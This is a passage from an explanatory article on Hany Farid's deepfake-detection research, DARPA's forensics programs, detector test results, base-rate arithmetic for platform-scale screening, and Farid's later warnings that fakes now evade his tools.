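Here Y(ω) gives the strength and phase of frequency ω, and the star reverses the sign of the phase. The program averages this over many short pieces of the recording. If the phases are unrelated, the results point in different directions and largely cancel, but if they are linked, the results add up. Synthetic voices usually showed stronger links than human ones. When the researchers disabled some connections in one speech-generating network, the links weakened, so the network's design probably contributed to them.

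They tested 1,845 recordings: 100 from nine human speakers on podcasts and the rest from Amazon, Apple, Baidu, Google and Lyrebird systems. The AUC was 0.99, even after recompression, but moderate background noise lowered it to about 0.9. Only about 30 human recordings were left for testing, and the same few speakers probably appeared in training, so the result is promising but narrow. Microsoft, Google and DARPA paid for the work, under the Kitware contract.

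### Zelenskyy and later tests

In March 2022 a crude deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering to Russia. Matyáš Boháček, then at a secondary school in Prague, and Farid extended the 2019 method to detect deepfakes of him. They used 506 minutes of authentic video from four settings, including press briefings and a bunker. They added 12 measures of the position of the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and eight of the voice, to the 20 measures of the face and head. The 40 measures give 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 correlations between pairs of measures (Boháček and Farid, 2022, *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*).

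At a setting that accepted 99.9 percent of authentic segments, the face measures alone caught 12.3 percent of lip-sync segments and the arm measures alone caught 1 percent. Together they caught 93.8 percent, and adding the voice raised this to 100 percent. One likely reason is that the joint model also contains correlations between the face and the arms, which altering the mouth can disturb. Some of Zelenskyy's habits are useful for detection, such as gesturing with his left arm while his right hangs at his side.

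The perfect score rests on only three minutes of deepfakes: two minutes from three commissioned lip-sync videos and one minute of the surrender video. The other "fakes" were genuine videos of other people. The pair cut the authentic video into overlapping ten-second segments, starting a new one about every 0.2 seconds, and divided them at random between training and testing. Nearly every test segment therefore shared most of its frames with training segments. The 2019 team had avoided this by assigning whole stretches of speech to either training or testing. The false alarm rate on a new Zelenskyy speech could be much higher than 0.1 percent.

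Boháček and Farid found that a model needs at least eight hours of video, and they withheld their model from the public so that forgers could not practice against it. MediFor had ended by then. In the acknowledgement of their earlier paper, they thank only the makers of the lip-sync fakes and do not mention DARPA funding.

By 2025 Farid thought that building a separate model for each person was unlikely to scale. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) instead compares the face in each frame with the face in every other frame of the same video. In a deepfake, the apparent identity varies more than in a real video or, sometimes, less. This method needs no reference video. It was 96.6 percent accurate on one kind of face-swap, but accuracy fell to 71.6 percent when the video's bitrate was cut by a quarter. On an older collection of fakes it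 was 48.3 percent, about the same as guessing. Retraining on similar examples raised accuracy to about 95 percent or better in both cases. Norman and Farid had not tested the method on videos from systems such as Sora and Veo, which generate a whole video from a written description.

Nobody appears to have tested the Zelenskyy model on newer fakes, but Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues tested similar detectors in *MOTIF* (2026). They compared their own person-specific detector, also called MOTIF, with two older ones, ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics, and with general detectors, of which LipForensics did best on good-quality video. One of their four test collections was DeepSpeak, which Farid's group built from webcam recordings and deepfakes made with newer software. The figures are AUCs.

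| Detector | All collections, good quality | All collections, recompressed | DeepSpeak face-swaps | DeepSpeak puppet-master | DeepSpeak lip-sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID-Reveal | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| POI-Forensics, video only | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| MOTIF | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| LipForensics | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The 2019 argument about laundering still holds overall, since recompression hurt the general detector far more than the person-specific ones. It holds less well for lip-sync fakes. On the recompressed ones from DeepSpeak, MOTIF fell to 0.72, slightly below LipForensics at 0.74.

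Affatato and colleagues also question how much such detectors learn from movement. Using only estimates of a person's face shape, they got an average AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.906 when they added expression and head position. Following the measurements over time instead of averaging them raised the AUC by only one or two hundredths. These results do not prove that movement is unimportant, because the shape estimates may have captured some of the expression. Farid's 2019 model used no description of face shape, and its correlations depend on movement over time, so the finding may not apply to it.

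## What Farid says this research can and cannot achieve

Farid has argued since at least 2019 that detectors can help an expert check a single doubtful file but cannot screen the whole internet for fakes. He told reporters and Congress this while MediFor was still running. Since then, more of his advice has been about platforms, payment companies and the law.

### The warnings of 2019

In June 2019, a week before his group presented its models of politicians, Farid told The Washington Post, "We are outgunned." He estimated that 100 people worked on making synthetic video for every one who worked on detecting it. *Top AI researchers race to detect ‘deepfake’ videos* (Harwell, 2019) gives no count to support this estimate, so it was probably an insider's impression. It also reports that much of the money for detection research came from DARPA, which sponsored more than a dozen groups. Farid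 was complaining about the size of the whole field, and he did not blame DARPA in the remarks Harwell quotes.

Nasir Memon of New York University was more pessimistic: "I worked on detection for 15 years. It doesn't work." He was referring to video on Facebook and WhatsApp. Most such services compress files, which obscures traces of manipulation.

On September 26, 2019, Farid and Siwei Lyu testified before a House subcommittee. In his written statement, *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Farid said that no existing technology could handle the many kinds of deepfake with the speed and accuracy the internet requires. He asked funding agencies to spend at least as much on detection as on the computer vision and graphics research that makes deepfakes possible. If his ratio of 100 to 1 was even roughly right, this would have required an enormous increase in detection funding.

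He addressed this request to funding agencies in general. In the transcript, published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020), Farid says nothing about DARPA or the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. Lyu said that DARPA sponsored most of the research on countering deepfakes, notably through MediFor, and that he wanted the NSF to fund more of it and set up a new program for emerging technologies.

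Farid told the members that Facebook and Google had begun to fund academics, including him, and that this was good. He still criticized the companies, saying, "They made this mess, they need to help fix it."

Farid's main complaint was that forensic research would be useless unless the big platforms acted on it. His example was an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that made her speech sound slurred. Farid said everybody knew it was fake, yet Facebook left it online, saying it was not the arbiter of truth. A better detector would not have changed that decision. YouTube removed the same video, according to Harwell.

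The subcommittee's chairwoman asked how likely it was, on a scale of 1 to 10, that a convincing deepfake of a candidate would appear during the 2020 election cycle. Farid said five, joking that this minimized his chances of being wrong, and added that simple disinformation still worked well. He expected politicians dismissing genuine recordings as deepfakes to become a problem sooner. Detectors are poorly suited to that problem because passing their tests does not prove that a video is genuine.

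Capture-time signing addresses it more directly. As a camera app records a photo or video, it extracts a digital signature from the content, signs it cryptographically and stores it on a secure server or a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can change unnoticed. Anyone can later compare a copy found online with the stored signature. Farid said the technology already existed and could handle billions of uploads a day. Its drawbacks, he said, were that people would have to use a special camera app and social media companies would have to build the signatures into their systems.

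Farid had a financial interest in this advice. He disclosed in a footnote to the written statement that he was a paid adviser to Truepic, a company that develops the technology. Two months earlier, The Wall Street Journal's *‘Deepfakes’ Trigger a Race to Fight Manipulated Photos and Videos* (2019) had reported that he had a financial stake in the company. Harwell found other researchers pursuing the idea too, although it could take years to get makers of phones, cameras and websites to agree.

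Signing images when they are recorded also has a gap that Farid did not mention at the hearing. The signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the camera recorded it, so a forger could get a valid signature for a fake by photographing it on a screen. The app would need to recognize re-photographed images, which is the problem Farid's group worked on with DARPA funding.

### A billion uploads a day

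Farid told Congress that Facebook receives about a billion uploads a day. The 2020 method that compares a person's face with their movements caught 91.8 percent of fakes on average and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of real clips. If 1 upload in 10,000 were fake and the method did equally well on all uploads, each day it would catch roughly 92,000 fakes and wrongly flag roughly 35 million real uploads.

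| | Fake | Authentic |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads per day | 100,000 | 999.9 million |
| Flagged | 91,800 | 35.0 million |
| Passed | 8,200 | 964.9 million |

Only about 1 flag in 380 would be correct. Reviewing a day's flags at one minute each would take about 73,000 people eight hours.

More generally, let p be the share of uploads that are fake, d the share of fakes that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate. The chance that a flagged item really is fake is

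dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or one mistake in 11,000 authentic items, without the detector missing any more fakes.

These numbers are only an illustration. Many uploads do not show anyone talking, the share of fakes is a guess, and the 2020 method needs reference video of each person.

The same detector would be much more useful to an analyst with a few doubtful files. If a newsroom has 100 suspicious clips and half are fake, the detector should catch about 46 of the 50 fakes and wrongly flag about 2 of the 50 real clips. Roughly 96 percent of its flags would be right.

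Farid's example of software that works at Facebook's scale is PhotoDNA, which he developed with Microsoft and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2008 and 2009. It extracts a signature from each upload and compares it with the signatures of known images of child sexual abuse. It does not judge whether a picture is authentic. The center received 18 million reports of such abuse material in 2018, and Farid told the subcommittee that PhotoDNA had found 97 or 98 percent of it. He said many other algorithms would make too many mistakes at that scale.

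He suggested using the same technique on known fakes, such as the Pelosi video. Once somebody had identified a fake, a platform could block every copy. An expert with slow tools could still help a platform with a billion uploads, as long as people were sharing copies of one file. But in a more recent interview, Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid says that matching cannot keep up with AI-generated sexual images because somebody can make 100 new ones in 30 seconds.

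### How detectors did under test

The results of Facebook's contest for deepfake detectors, published in June 2020, largely support Farid's view. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, reports that more than 2,100 contestants submitted over 3,500 systems. To provide training data, Facebook hired more than 3,000 actors, made 115,000 ten-second clips and altered about 85 percent of them. Several systems scored above 82 percent on a public test of 4,000 new clips. The best score was 65 percent on a later hidden test of 10,000 clips, half of them from the internet.

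According to Meta (2020), then called Facebook, the engineer Selim Seferbekov's system won the hidden test after ranking fourth on the public one, and the runner-up had ranked 37th on the public test.

Kahn describes the 65 percent as the share of videos that the winning system classified correctly, but it is probably something else. Social Media Today quotes Facebook's exact figure, 65.18 percent, which Facebook called "average precision". The contest ranked entries by log loss, which depends on the probability pᵢ that a system gives to the right answer for each of N clips:

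L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518. This suggests that the 65 percent figure is the geometric mean, a kind of average, of the probabilities the system gave to the right answers, so the winner may have classified more than 65 percent of the clips correctly. The result was still weak, because a system that answered "50 percent" for every clip would score 50 percent on this scale.

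On either reading, the detectors did much worse on unfamiliar videos. The contest is weaker evidence about the methods from Farid's group, because none of the winners looked for traces that cameras leave in files. Facebook thought either that such traces do not help against deepfakes or that the contestants did not know enough about them.

The contest also did not include forgers trying to beat a particular detector. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, and Farid studied that case in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020). They attacked a detector of AI-generated images that had an AUC of 0.95. With full access to the detector, they reduced its AUC to 0.0005, so it almost always rated a fake as more authentic than a real picture. With no access, they still reduced the AUC to 0.22. The second result is probably more important in practice, since most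 forgers will not have a copy of the detector.

Ordinary damage to files also remains a problem. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest with 337 participants for detectors that have to work on degraded images. The organizers call a detector "nearly worthless" in the real world if slight degradation defeats it.

### DARPA's case for detection

Matt Turek thought a detector could be worthwhile without catching everything. He told Harwell that governments had always been able to manipulate media, but argued that good detection would make forgery too costly for groups with fewer resources. His comparison with spam filters fits this view, because a filter that misses some spam still makes spamming less profitable.

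The argument about cost looks weaker now than in 2019 because forgery has become far cheaper. By 2026, Farid was telling students that a criminal with no technical skill could impersonate anyone online with one photograph and ten seconds of audio.

Turek's case for using detectors to sort files is stronger, and DARPA designed one MediFor prototype to run in the cloud and process large volumes of files. GovCIO Media also reports that DARPA put models of how people move their heads and faces into a tool for checking videos of prominent people, such as the president. The description fits the method that Farid's group published in 2019, although the article does not name the group.

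Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, told Harwell that such a tool would help national leaders but not local politicians or journalists. Farid wanted news organizations to have it, but sharing it more widely makes it easier for forgers to study.

DARPA continued the work in a second program, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which ended in September 2024. DARPA wanted software that could also infer which person or organization a file came from and whether someone made it for a malicious purpose. Turek said that DARPA was working with defense, intelligence and law enforcement agencies to put the tools into use, and that it was in the government's interest to make them widely available. In March 2024 DARPA announced a public catalog of SemaFor's open-source tools and AI FORCE, a series of open contests in detecting AI-generated images.

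Most of these agencies are probably more like the newsroom with its 100 doubtful clips than like Facebook. They can choose which files to examine, and they employ people who can follow up on a low score. DARPA's case and Farid's testimony therefore conflict less than they seem to.

### Farid's advice since starting a company

Memon told Harwell in 2019 that there was no money in detecting fakes. GetReal, a company Farid cofounded, began working on detection in 2022. Maiberg (2026), in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*, describes the company as specializing in detecting deepfakes and other AI-generated images.

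In the Scientific American interview, Farid says the hardest part is keeping false alarms very rare. People would soon ignore a tool that kept flagging their real colleagues as fake, as they ignore car alarms. A detector also has to be fast and explainable. When Farid testifies in court, he describes the particular trace he looked for and shows that he found it, rather than telling a jury that something is fake because a computer classified it that way. Unlike a neural network that gives only a score, the shadow and reflection tests suit this approach well because a juror can see whether the lines meet.

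Farid also expects reliable detection to come sooner for live video calls than for files, because an impostor on a call has to produce the fake in real time, while someone making a file can work on it all day. The reasoning is sound, but it also suits GetReal, which sells a product that checks Zoom, Teams and Webex calls.

Much of his other advice has little to do with detection. He wants the law to let victims sue companies whose products cause foreseeable harm. For sexual deepfakes, he would pursue app stores, payment networks and the few dozen companies that host the images, because he considers chasing individual images hopeless. He worked on early versions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the American law against posting intimate images without consent, but now calls it terrible, partly because it gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image, when he thinks most of the damage happens in the first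 90 seconds.

This advice is less obviously good for GetReal's business than his forecast about video calls. Farid and his wife also protect themselves without software, using a secret word they agreed on in case one of them ever calls with an emergency. After somebody cloned Farid's voice and called a lawyer working with him on a sensitive case, he and the lawyer agreed on a code word too.

### What he said in 2026

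*The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*, published in The New York Times in June 2026, reported that Farid had stopped trusting his eyes over the previous six months. His research had found that most people could no longer tell real photographs, voices and videos from fakes, and he had begun to fail his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said, according to PYMNTS. He now draws shadow lines in his head for every image he sees. He told The New York Times that human vision would be "utterly useless" for spotting fakes within a year or two.

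Farid was more confident about what he could measure. UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026) reprints part of the profile, in which he tells a class at Berkeley that he can still solve almost any case. He can analyze mannerisms and voice, and can sometimes measure a pulse, which an AI avatar lacks, from tiny changes in skin color. DARPA may have had no part in the pulse test, since Google gave Farid a grant in 2019 to expose fake videos using "physiological signals".

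He told the students that the difficulty was time. He said that the half-life of a typical social media post was under 90 seconds and that "the whole ballgame's basically over" within 20 minutes. If attention halved every 90 seconds, only about 0.01 percent would be left after 20 minutes. Even a correct analysis will therefore usually come too late for an ordinary post, though some posts last much longer because people keep sharing them, and a court can wait weeks for an answer. He answered "We're pretty screwed" when a student asked whether there was a solution in the near future.

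In July, Farid went further and said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created, according to *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), from the public radio program Here & Now. He may still be able to solve most cases, since an examiner can combine several tests and develop new ones. But there seems to be no published success rate for his casework, so outsiders have to rely on his word.

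By October he was estimating that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News. If that is even roughly right, the calculation for Facebook changes, because a platform could check only its most popular posts, which would be far fewer than a billion a day. With half of those posts fake, a detector as good as the 2020 method would be right about 96 percent of the time when it flagged one. But it would have to catch 92 percent of fakes within minutes, and Farid's remark in July gives some reason to doubt that it could.
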